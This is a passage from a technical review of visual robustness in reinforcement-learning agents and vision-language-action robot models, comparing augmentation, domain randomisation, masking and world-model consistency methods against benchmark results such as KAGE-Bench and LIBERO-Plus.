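A low score can be more informative about attacks, because an attacker could use any damaging fixed change within the attack's size limit. Low scores on KAGE-Bench are rarely informative in this way, because most of its changes are far larger than the usual limits.

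None of the five benchmarks includes changes optimised against the agent, so Oikarinen et al. and Nie et al. had to add their own attacks to Procgen. A benchmark with a finite list of renderings, such as the 128 background images, can still yield a worst case without new training if the researchers publish the result for each rendering. For the continuous scales of the Distracting Control Suite, a tester could search within a limit of, say, 0.1 for the camera angle that lowers the agent's score most, and compare that score with the average over random angles within the same limit.

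## Training remedies and which of the two problems they improve

If an agent that failed on a purple background copes with it after training on random patches of colour, it probably failed because its original training images lacked variety. A remedy that works is therefore evidence about the cause of the failure, provided that nothing else changed. Researchers have mostly tested the remedies below on fixed changes, so the results show how they affect visual generalisation but largely not whether they improve resistance to attack.

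### What random alterations train a network to ignore

Data augmentation means training an agent on randomly altered copies of its images while keeping the actions and rewards the same. The simplest version is RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2020. It alters the images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours, but does not change the learning algorithm.

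The linear network from the theory section shows what this can achieve. Suppose the network has to output the number $y$ for the image $x$, and training adds a random brightness offset $c$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to every pixel. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w\cdot x+c\sum_i w_i+b-y\big)^2\Big]=(w\cdot x+b-y)^2+\sigma^2\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2$$

The last term penalises the sum of the weights, which training pictures of equal total brightness had left free.

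However, the random offsets do not protect against attacks. The network with half its weights at +0.01 and half at −0.01 incurs no penalty and remains as vulnerable as before.

Independent random noise on each pixel does better in principle, because it adds a penalty of $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which favours smaller weights, and smaller weights reduce the effect of an attack. But the penalty is weak. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.007 to this network's squared error, while an attack of 0.1 per pixel moves its score by about 7.

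For a linear network, augmentation reduces sensitivity only to the kinds of variation it adds. Deep networks may generalise further, but training on one kind of alteration is not guaranteed to protect an agent against another.

### Why altered images can destabilise value learning

Agents such as DQN learn the value of an action partly from their own later estimates. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to the image $o'$, the training target is

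$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(o',a')$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. If training also alters $o'$, the target changes with every new crop or colour, although nothing in the game has changed.

Taking the maximum adds to the error because it favours estimates that are too high. Suppose that two actions are each worth 10 and that the alteration moves each estimate up or down by 1, independently and with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the other, so it averages 10.5. If this happens at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, the accumulated error $e$ satisfies $e=0.99\,(e+0.5)$, which gives 49.5. Practical algorithms have safeguards against overestimation, so a real agent's error need not become this large, but a small error in each target can still grow into a large one.

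DrQ limits the problem by shifting images randomly by only a few pixels and averaging the estimates over several shifted copies. This works less well for strong alterations, such as blending in a photograph, which can change an estimate a lot.

SVEA (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) allows strong alterations by keeping them out of the target. It computes $y$ from the clean image $o'$ and trains the network to match it from both a clean and an altered version of the present image:

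$$\alpha\big(Q(o,a)-y\big)^2+\beta\big(Q(\tau(o),a)-y\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the alteration, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. An odd crop or colour can then produce a bad prediction but not a bad target, except indirectly, through what it does to the shared network. The price is extra computation, since every update has to process the altered copies as well. (Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, describe SVEA as mixing clean and altered targets, but what it mixes is the two errors above.)

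Park and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ that uses random shifts. They trained both agents on clean images and tested them under changes of colour, lighting, background and camera position. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average return was 626 for DrQ-v2 and 726 for SVEA. On four simulated robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, the averages were 41 and 83. Small shifts evidently did not give these agents enough variety in training.

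### Colour patches and crops in the platform game

Cherepanov and colleagues tried five augmentation-based methods on eight of the hardest settings in KAGE-Bench. The only one that learned the game was PPO combined with RAD using colour cutout, which covers random rectangles of the picture with random colours. The table compares its returns under the test rendering with those of plain PPO. Returns closer to zero are better, and the gap is the difference between the training and test returns.

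| Change in the test | PPO: return | PPO: gap | Colour cutout: return | Colour cutout: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background to noise | −1,979 | 1,868 | −304 | 292 |
| Black background to purple | −1,489 | 1,464 | −261 | 248 |
| Seven shapes identical to the figure | −618 | 418 | −191 | 178 |
| Four coloured lights | −757 | 639 | −535 | 523 |
| Maximum brightness | −632 | 507 | −323 | 313 |
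| Hue turned by 180 degrees | −856 | 728 | −683 | 672 |
| Bright light in the centre | −1,071 | 491 | −577 | 565 |
| Cyan platforms to red | −280 | 161 | −605 | 594 |

Colour cutout improved the test return in seven of the eight settings. The largest gains were on the two new backgrounds, where the gap shrank by more than 80 per cent. This supports the theory that an agent trained on black fails because some of its weights never receive a useful training signal. Random rectangles add colour to regions that would otherwise stay black, and the agent then performs much better on noise, although it never trained on noise as a background.

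Large gaps remain. The success rate rose from 6 to 34 per cent with seven lookalike shapes on the screen, and from 4 to 23 per cent with four lights, compared with 100 per cent in training.

Under the central light, augmentation widened the gap even though it improved the test return by almost 500 points. Plain PPO had a training return of −581 because several of its runs failed, while the augmented agents averaged −12. Plain PPO would rank higher on the gap alone, which illustrates why Kirk and colleagues advise reporting test performance first.

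Colour cutout reduced the agents' success on red platforms from 32 to 4 per cent. The agents may have learned to treat any patch that was not cyan as a distraction, though Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this. The result under the hue filter fits this explanation, since turning the hue by 180 degrees changes cyan to red, and the augmented agents succeeded in only 3 per cent of those runs. Augmentation is based on the assumption that whatever it varies is irrelevant, but the colour of a patch had helped these agents to recognise the ground. If this explanation is right, recolouring the platforms themselves during training should solve the problem.

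Some of the improvement in the other settings may come from differences in implementation rather than from augmentation. The augmented agents used official PyTorch code connected to the game through a wrapper, while plain PPO ran in a separate implementation. That difference could partly explain the augmented agents' perfect training record. Running the PyTorch version without augmentation would show how much it contributed.

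The other four methods failed even in training, with success rates of about 1 per cent. They were RAD with random crops resized to fill the screen, DrQ, SVEA and CURL, which trains the encoder to match two altered copies of the same image. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that spatial alterations disrupted the on-screen positions an agent needs to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps. Cropping also removed the figure from some images.

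This explanation is convincing for the resized crops, because the same algorithm learned well with colour cutout and resizing changes how many pixels separate the figure from the edge. It is less convincing for DrQ, because a shift moves the figure and the cliff together and leaves the distance between them unchanged, unless it pushes one of them out of the picture. DrQ, SVEA and CURL are also off-policy, unlike PPO, which means they learn from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. Cherepanov and colleagues do not report an off-policy agent trained without spatial alterations, so the failure could come from the algorithms, their settings or the alterations.

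Random shifts should also be tested on the Atari agents that collapsed when Korkmaz moved the picture by one or two pixels. If training with shifts of up to four pixels prevented the collapse, the cause would have been too little variety in position during training; otherwise, it would have to be something else.

### Varying the simulator instead of the picture

Domain randomisation changes the simulated scene before the renderer draws it. It can vary the colours, textures and lighting of particular objects, whereas most augmentation alters the pixels of the finished image without distinguishing between objects. Robotics researchers use it to prepare agents for the real world, in the hope that reality will look like another variation of the simulator.

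In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained with and without visual randomisation. They trained the agents with PPO to control simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms from camera images. Some agents also received measurements of the arm's own joints (proprioceptive input).

The agents trained on varied scenes coped better with unfamiliar visual changes, whether these affected part of the scene or all of it. They also needed more training experience and more of the network's capacity to represent what they saw. Without proprioceptive input, they relied on fewer, more dependable visual cues. This is to be expected if randomisation works by breaking the link between the task and cues that happen to stay constant in a single scene.

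Training on varied scenes can still leave gaps. Dai and colleagues found that, under some training conditions, randomised agents failed on the simulator's default appearance, which was much simpler than the scenes they had trained on. The default scene may be unfamiliar to the network, even though a person would find it easier, because random colours and textures seldom produce a plain scene. A designer who wants an agent to work in the default scene should therefore include it in training and not assume that harder scenes cover it.

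The comparison also shows why a better score is not enough to determine what an agent learned. Randomised agents relied more on their memory of earlier frames, so some of their robustness may come from combining several views over time. Agents that act on single frames, like those in the platform game, could not benefit from this.

### Removing the background or dividing the image into objects

Augmentation asks the network to learn what to ignore. Another approach is to remove the distraction before the policy receives the image.

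MaDi, a method by Grooten and colleagues, adds a small network that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by these weights. The network learns from the same reward-based signal as the rest of the agent, so nobody has to label the distractions. OCCAM, developed by Blüml and colleagues for Atari games, keeps the areas around detected objects and blanks out the rest. In SegDAC, by Brown and Berseth, pretrained vision models divide the image into segments. The agent receives each segment as a token, a list of numbers that describes it, and learns which tokens matter.

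If such a method works, the agent originally failed because it had access to irrelevant pixels. A good mask would remove three of the four additions that made Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent fail: the moving square and the two sets of lines. It might well miss the fourth, a rectangle the size of a brick, because the rectangle could be mistaken for a brick.

Masks of this kind would do less for some of the other failures. A red boxer is still red after the mask removes everything around him, so a policy that depends on the boxer's colour would still fail. In Pong, an object mask would keep the opponent's paddle because it is an object, and so would also keep the misleading link between the paddle's height and the ball's. The agent would have to learn to ignore the paddle, and it has no incentive to do so in ordinary Pong.

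A mask could also make attacks harder. If it keeps only 5 per cent of the pixels, or about 353, and each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, an attack of 0.01 per pixel moves the score by 0.035, compared with 0.71 for the full image. This calculation assumes that the mask does not change, but a network computes the mask from the image, so an attacker could try to make it hide the ball or let part of the background through. A fair attack on a masked agent and any certificate for it therefore have to include the masking network.

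Dependence on a detector or segmentation model is also the main drawback of OCCAM and SegDAC. These models take time to run and can make their own errors when the picture changes. MaDi doesn't need such a model, but it has to learn from reward which pixels are relevant, which may be slow in a game where reward is rare.

### Consistent predictions in a world model

A model-based agent learns to predict what will happen and uses those predictions to choose actions. TD-MPC2, for instance, has an encoder that turns an image into a latent state (a list of numbers) and a dynamics network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Before each move, the agent tries out candidate action sequences in this model and takes the first action of a good sequence.

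Park and colleagues argue that when an agent predicts with a learned model, a visual change first produces a misleading latent state, and the error then grows as the agent feeds each prediction into the next. Their method, VIGOR, trains the model to make the same predictions whether or not the image has been changed.

For half of the images in each training batch, VIGOR applies only a weak alteration, a random shift of up to four pixels. For the other half, it also blends in a random photograph at equal strength. Starting from these images, the dynamics network predicts several steps ahead, and a loss pulls each prediction towards the encoding of the weakly altered frame that actually followed:

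$$\big\lVert d(\hat z_{t+h-1},a_{t+h-1})-z^{\text{weak}}_{t+h}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the dynamics network, $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state, $a$ is the action and $h$ counts the steps. As in SVEA, the target is computed without the strong alteration. A second loss reduces the distance between the encodings of a weakly and a strongly altered copy of the same frame, after both encodings are scaled to length 1. Together, the two losses directly reduce the distance between representations in Lyu and colleagues' bound.

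The test used ten training runs per agent. The table gives the average return over the altered scenes. SRM is an augmentation method that removes random bands of spatial frequencies from the image, and DreamerV3 is another model-based agent.

| Agent | DeepMind Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
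| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR clearly improves both model-based agents, but its lead over SRM, the best earlier method, is less clear. On the Control Suite it beats SRM by only 3.4 per cent, and on the pole swing-up task VIGOR scores 746.0 and SRM 745.7. On Robosuite VIGOR's mean is 43.6 per cent higher, but averaging only the middle half of the results gives 59 for VIGOR and 51 for SRM, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the difference in the mean comes from two tasks, opening a door and inserting a peg. In lifting a cube and fitting a nut, VIGOR's average returns are only 35 and 16.

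Park and colleagues tested versions of VIGOR with parts removed on two tasks from each benchmark, and these results are the most useful for explaining the failures. Full VIGOR scored 823 on the Control Suite and 238 on Robosuite. With strongly altered images but neither of the two consistency losses, it scored 627 and 79. With both losses but only the weak shifts, it scored 690 and 113. These agents therefore needed both varied images and a training signal to make the same prediction from different images of the same state.

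Too much variety also hurt performance on the Control Suite, where applying both the shift and the photograph to every image lowered the score to 516, well below the score with shifts alone. On Robosuite, the same version scored 189, better than shifts alone. The right amount of alteration seems to depend on the task and on how much the test scenes differ from the training scenes, which a user may not know in advance.

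The evidence that errors compound across predictions is mixed. Removing the loss on the dynamics network more than halved the Robosuite score, to 111, while removing the loss on the encoder only lowered it to 211, so the predictions do matter. But plain TD-MPC2 did only slightly worse than DrQ-v2, which makes no such predictions, and the difference would probably be larger if compounding errors were the main source of failure. TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead by default, which leaves little room for errors to grow within a single plan.

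Park and colleagues also claim that VIGOR's robustness comes from consistency and not from the choice of alteration, but their more detailed results show that, while consistency helps the agent ignore a disturbance, the alterations used in training still determine which disturbances it learns to ignore. When they replaced the photographs with random convolutions, which change colours and textures, or with SRM, the agents still did well on three tasks. However, the version with random convolutions did well only under changes of colour, and its performance dropped sharply when a video replaced the background.

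The same limit appeared in a separate test, where Park and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees in an easy version and 72 degrees in a hard one. Every method, including VIGOR, did much worse, and none controlled the body reliably. Some of the loss comes from missing information, because the body was out of the picture in certain views. The rest suggests a gap in training, since a shift of four pixels does not prepare an agent for a view from another angle.

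VIGOR needs about as many steps of experience as plain TD-MPC2, but each step takes longer to process. After three to four hours of training, its normalised score was 0.37 lower than TD-MPC2's, on a scale where the best scores are near 1. From hour 14 onwards, the difference stayed between 0.06 and 0.14.

### Does any remedy improve both properties?

Adversarial training is the remedy with the most evidence from both kinds of test, but so far it has clearly improved only resistance to attack. Agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL still failed under the small shifts and rotations that Korkmaz tested. RADIAL agents also resisted attacks on new Procgen levels, but that is different from playing those levels better.

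The experiments described here do not show whether the remedies that improve visual generalisation also make agents more resistant to attacks. Cherepanov and colleagues did not attack the agents trained with colour cutout, and the tests that Park and colleagues report for VIGOR, SVEA and SRM use changes chosen without reference to the policy. There are reasons to expect either result.

These remedies may offer little protection against an attacker, partly because of the pictures they train on. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. Suppose that a linear network's weights alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 like the squares of a chessboard. Blending in a photograph then barely affects the score, because neighbouring pixels cancel, so training on photographs barely changes these weights. An attacker can still use a chessboard pattern to move the score by the full 0.71.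 VIGOR's consistency losses would not help either, because they compare only the altered copies.

Domain randomisation might even make attacks easier. Dai and colleagues found that their randomised agents had larger weights, and in the linear example an attack's effect grows in proportion to the size of the weights. This may not hold in a deep network, where larger weights in one layer can be offset by smaller ones in the next. Larger weights can also increase the margin by which the best action outscores the others, which makes the agent's choice harder to change.

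However, a network that relies only on a few dependable cues gives an attacker fewer pixels to exploit, as in the example of the mask. Training on varied pictures may have unintentionally pushed agents towards relying on such cues. Researchers could measure this by attacking existing agents, including any mask or planner they use, without developing a new training method.

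## Robots and large vision-language-action models

The agents in the game experiments started with random weights and trained only on images from one game. Many robot policies now start from networks already trained on huge collections of photographs, text and robot recordings. If the game agents failed mainly because their training images all looked alike, these policies should handle a new background or different lighting better. The better policies do, but most still fail often when the camera is in a new position.

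### Pretrained vision in 2020

Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, tested an early version of this idea. They trained vision networks on standard tasks, such as dividing an image into objects (segmentation) or estimating which way each surface faces (surface normals). They then froze the networks and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on their output instead of on pixels. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, or pick up a cube and place it somewhere. They tested each policy after changing the table, floor or background to flat colours not used in training. They also trained some policies with domain randomisation, in this case random textures in the simulator. The table below gives success rates in per cent.

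| Policy's input | Random textures in training | Reach: training | Reach: test | Pick and place: training | Pick and place: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Segmentation features | No | 100 | 88 | 100 | 92 |
| Surface-normal features | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pixels | Yes | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Segmentation features | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Surface-normal features | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

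The reaching policy trained on pixels failed under new colours, much as the Breakout agent did when rectangles were added. Random textures helped a little in the test but made the task harder to learn. Surface normals solved the problem completely, which makes sense because the direction a surface faces doesn't depend on its colour. The pixel policies scored zero on picking and placing because they never learned the task, so those scores don't measure the effect of new colours.

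The comparison with domain randomisation is not quite fair. The vision networks originally learned from indoor scenes, and Chen and colleagues then trained them further on images from the robot simulator. For the results in the table, they retrained the networks from scratch for longer. If the simulator images had varied textures, the vision networks were trained on the variety that the pixel policy lacked. The results are good evidence for training perception separately from control, but weaker evidence that pretraining on unrelated images is enough.

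### From an image and an instruction to an action

A vision-language-action model takes one or more camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA, an open model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, is a typical example. Two pretrained vision networks turn the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the instruction. OpenVLA splits the range of each movement, such as how far the gripper moves sideways, into 256 steps and picks one the way a language model picks the next word. Other models, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of smooth movements.

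Most of these models learn by imitation. OpenVLA trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and users then fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks. Sometimes reinforcement learning follows, in which the robot attempts the task and is rewarded when it succeeds.

The Atari results do not show whether reinforcement learning itself makes agents fragile. Testing a model trained only to imitate demonstrations can help answer this. If it also fails when the images change, reinforcement learning is not necessary for this fragility.

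### LIBERO-Plus: camera, lighting, background and image quality

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks on which many models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by imperceptible shifts in the objects' positions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, therefore altered the tasks in seven ways, one at a time. Four of the changes affect only the picture: the position of the camera, the lighting, the textures of the room and table, and the image quality (blur or fog, which they call sensor noise). The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the ten models they tested.

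| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |

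OpenVLA was extensively pretrained and learned only by imitation, yet its success rate fell almost to zero under new lighting and under new camera positions. So this kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning, and pretraining does not reliably prevent it.

Changes in lighting and background affected the stronger models much less. In Fei and colleagues' results, no model that began above 90 per cent success fell below 59 per cent under new lighting or below 78 per cent under a new background. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, write that success on this benchmark can fall from 95 per cent to below 30 under modest changes of lighting or background, but Fei and colleagues attribute that fall to changes in the camera and the robot's starting position.

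Part of this stability comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Without it, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT (an improved version of OpenVLA) under camera changes fell from 60 to 17 per cent. These changes affect only the camera that overlooks the table, so a model with a wrist camera still has one undisturbed view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs, but their success rate fell almost to zero when both views were black.

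### Which of these changes are small

The camera changes range from barely noticeable to drastic. Fei and colleagues moved the camera back to between 1.01 and 2 times its usual distance, turned it by 2 to 10 degrees, or moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. In an image 224 pixels wide, moving the camera back by 1 per cent shifts the edges of the picture by about one pixel. With a field of view of 45 degrees, turning it by 2 degrees shifts everything by about 10 pixels, or 4.5 per cent of the width. The one-pixel shift that ruined the performance of Korkmaz's Atari agent was about 1.2 per cent of the width of its image. A camera moved 75 degrees around the table gives an entirely different view.

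The published averages combine all these sizes, so they don't show whether the models fail under the smallest changes. Nor do the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Fei and colleagues describe the levels as increasing intensity, but they assigned each altered task to a level by counting how many of four models solved it. Those four models' success rates therefore have to fall from the first level to the last, whatever the size of the changes.

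The other visual changes are also hard to call small. The lighting can change to red, and the image-quality tests range from slight blur to dense fog that may hide the object from a person too.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance among successful runs, and a little algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

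$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}<\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

When two changes are combined, the model keeps a smaller share of its successes than it would if their effects multiplied. If they did multiply, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in about 53 per cent of runs with both a new camera position and new lighting. The measure was consistently negative, as in the Distracting Control Suite, though some of the pairs included non-visual changes, such as a new starting position for the robot.

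### What pretraining and varied demonstrations add

*TBD-VLA* (2026) tests pretraining more directly by comparing one model with and without it. Large-scale pretraining raised the success rate by 58 percentage points under camera changes and 28 under poor image quality. Changes in lighting and background did much less harm even without pretraining. On one set of tasks, the model without pretraining succeeded in 99 per cent of runs under new lighting and 95 per cent with new backgrounds, but in only 32 per cent with new camera positions. Pretraining probably helped because its data contained more varied views, though OpenVLA's 1.1 per cent shows that a large collection of robot data does not guarantee such a gain.

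Fei and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training data by fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes with altered scenes. Success under camera changes rose from 56 to 93 per cent, although the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, a modest step beyond the training data. They did not vary the robot's starting position in training, and success under that change rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. As with augmentation in games, the training seems to help mostly with the kinds of change it includes.

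Recent models handle changes in lighting and background fairly well, but camera changes remain difficult. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates of 98 per cent under new lighting, 93 per cent with new backgrounds and 70 per cent with new camera positions. For *ΔWAM* (2026), the corresponding figures are 87, 94 and 61 per cent, and the best competing model reached about 76 per cent on the camera changes. Scores on this benchmark are not always comparable, because only some methods train on its altered scenes.

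### Stable behaviour and memorised movements

A policy can also be stable because it responds too little to the scene. When Zhou and colleagues removed the object that the robot was supposed to pick up, the model still reached for the object's usual position. When they moved an object instead, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely at displacements above 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4.

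Zhou and colleagues report a fall from above 90 per cent to zero, but it comes mainly from moved objects and changed tasks, which are not visual shifts. The effect of new backgrounds and lighting varied between models and sets of tasks.

A model that repeats memorised movements would look robust to a new background, just as the policy that always runs and jumps in the platform game is unaffected by the background. But the robot models did use their images, since they failed when all the images were black. They may have used them mostly to recognise a familiar scene and much less to find the object. A test of visual robustness should therefore also move the object, so that a model cannot score well by repeating the same movement.

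### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA to pick up and place objects with a simulated arm. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, after which adding more brought no improvement. The other started from 140 demonstrations, then trained with PPO and received rewards for holding the right object and for placing it. Both trained with 16 table surfaces, 16 objects and varied positions.

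The tests used new table surfaces or blended a texture into the picture. The texture covered either the whole image or only the objects and the arm. Its weight was 0.3 (weak) or 0.5 (strong), and its crop and size changed at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds, and the loss in percentage points.

| Picture | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Loss: imitation | Loss: reinforcement learning |
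|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Texture on objects and arm, weak | 71.9 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Texture on objects and arm, strong | 55.7 | 63.0 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| Texture on whole image, weak | 70.8 | 85.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Texture on whole image, strong | 50.5 | 66.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the better policy under every picture, but it also lost more points in four of the five tests. Measured as a share of the original success rate, its loss was larger in three tests and smaller in two. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning either narrows or widens the gap. (Liu and colleagues also report a 42.6 per cent advantage on unseen objects and tables, but that test changed the objects too. With new tables alone,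 the advantage is about 17 per cent.)

The advantage was far greater when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose, where reinforcement learning succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and imitation in 34. This is because a robot that learns by trial and error gets into many positions that no demonstration contains and has to recover from them. But trying different movements doesn't change the colour of the table, and Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that neither kind of training made the robot robust to visual changes beyond the range of tables used in training.

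The results for RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT further trained with reinforcement learning, fit this explanation. In tests by Fei and colleagues, its success rates were within three percentage points of the original model's under all four visual changes. However, OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97 per cent of unaltered runs, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve it.

Grooten and Vanschoren obtained much larger improvements with two models that had more to learn, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. They trained each model with PPO on one set of LIBERO tasks and tested it before and after on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in per cent.

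| Picture | π0.5: imitation | π0.5: after PPO | GR00T: imitation | GR00T: after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8 | 93.2 | 42.0 | 95.4 |
| New textures | 89.2 | 95.0 | 41.2 | 90.4 |
| New lighting | 83.6 | 95.9 | 31.5 | 87.7 |
| New camera position | 17.0 | 45.7 | 14.6 | 39.4 |
| Poor image quality | 12.8 | 40.7 | 23.4 | 50.4 |

For camera changes, PPO narrowed π0.5's gap from 62 to 48 points but widened GR00T's from 27 to 56. GR00T's gap was small before PPO only because the model could barely do the task. PPO more than doubled GR00T's success with new camera positions, which would matter more to a user than the gap.

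These gaps are approximate because the altered and unaltered scores come from different sets of episodes. This is probably why π0.5, before PPO, appears to do better with new textures than without them. Each result also comes from a single training run.

A higher average success rate can hide new failures. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner that directs a frozen vision-language-action model. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's overall success on LIBERO-Plus from 66.7 to 72.2 per cent, and its success under new lighting by 7 points. The planner succeeded in 1,547 episodes where the earlier version had failed, but failed in 999 where the earlier version had succeeded.

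### Rewarding the right response to a change

A reward for finishing the task does not indicate which parts of the picture the model should ignore. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, address this by showing the model two altered versions of each image during PPO training. In $o^{\text{same}}$, the background is different and irrelevant objects are gone, but the robot should act as before. In $o^{\text{moved}}$, the target object is in a different position, so the robot should act differently. The loss is

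$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,D\big[\pi(o),\pi(o^{\text{same}})\big]-\beta\,\min\Big(c,\;D\big[\pi(o),\pi(o^{\text{moved}})\big]\Big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $c$ is a cap that stops the last term from growing without limit. The second term penalises a change of behaviour when only the decoration changes. The third rewards a change of behaviour when the object moves, which should discourage the model from repeating a memorised movement.

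In simulation, Peng and colleagues report an average improvement over plain PPO of 16.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 9.1 for OpenVLA, across changes that included lighting, textures, camera position and target position. The models also did better under new lighting, although neither extra term had used lighting changes. The method needs labels showing which pixels belong to the robot and the relevant objects. A simulator provides these labels, but on a real robot a segmentation model would have to estimate them.

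Ordinary augmentation can severely reduce the performance of these large models. Grooten and Vanschoren blended random photographs into the training images at equal strength. When the actor, the part of the model that chooses actions, received the altered images, success fell almost to zero. When only the critic, the part that estimates future reward, received them, π0.5's average success over five kinds of altered scene rose from 73.9 to 81.7 per cent.

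A likely reason for the collapse is that PPO compares the probability of each action before and after an update:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid\tilde o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

The robot collected its experience with the clean image $o$, but the actor now receives the altered image $\tilde o$. If an action has a probability of 0.5 given $o$ and 0.1 given $\tilde o$, the ratio $w$ is 0.2 before any weight has changed. PPO limits updates according to this ratio, which now reflects both learning and the altered image. Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO clipped an unusually large share of the updates, though they attribute this to bad actions from the actor.

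The success of critic-only augmentation is harder to explain, because the actor never received an altered image and the pretrained vision and language network was frozen. The altered images could influence the actor only by changing the critic's estimates. Better estimates may have made the policy more skilful overall, since success in unaltered scenes also rose, from 93 to 98 per cent. The same photographs did not raise GR00T's average score, but random shifts of up to 10 pixels raised it from 66 to 76 per cent, with the largest improvement under camera changes. Grooten and Vanschoren estimated the noise by repeatedly evaluating one trained version of each model, which does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

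### Attacks on robot models

None of these robot experiments optimises an image against the model it tests, so they measure visual generalisation, not adversarial robustness. *RobustVLA* (2025) comes closest in its training method. Peng and colleagues describe the method as penalising the model's Jacobian, which measures how strongly each output responds to each input. Adversarial attacks exploit this sensitivity. However, one of the paper's tests rotates the image and adds noise to the robot's actions, and neither change depends on the model. *RobustVLA* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning was not enough to cope with the two together, but this result does not show how much of the difficulty was visual.

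Tests with fixed camera positions can still give some idea of the worst case. The final version of LIBERO-Plus contains 1,599 camera changes for 40 original tasks, or about 40 per task, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 56 per cent of them. If an attacker could choose the most damaging position for each task, the model would succeed only on tasks it completes from every tested position. Unless the failures are concentrated in a few tasks, its success rate would probably be close to zero. This calculation needs no access to the network's weights, but it does not cover changes too small for a person to notice.

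### Physical robots

Almost all the evidence so far comes from simulators. The exception is a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained navigation policies in one simulated building and ran them on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in two real buildings. They chose navigation because its physics is easier to simulate than that of grasping, so most of the difference between simulator and reality should be visual.

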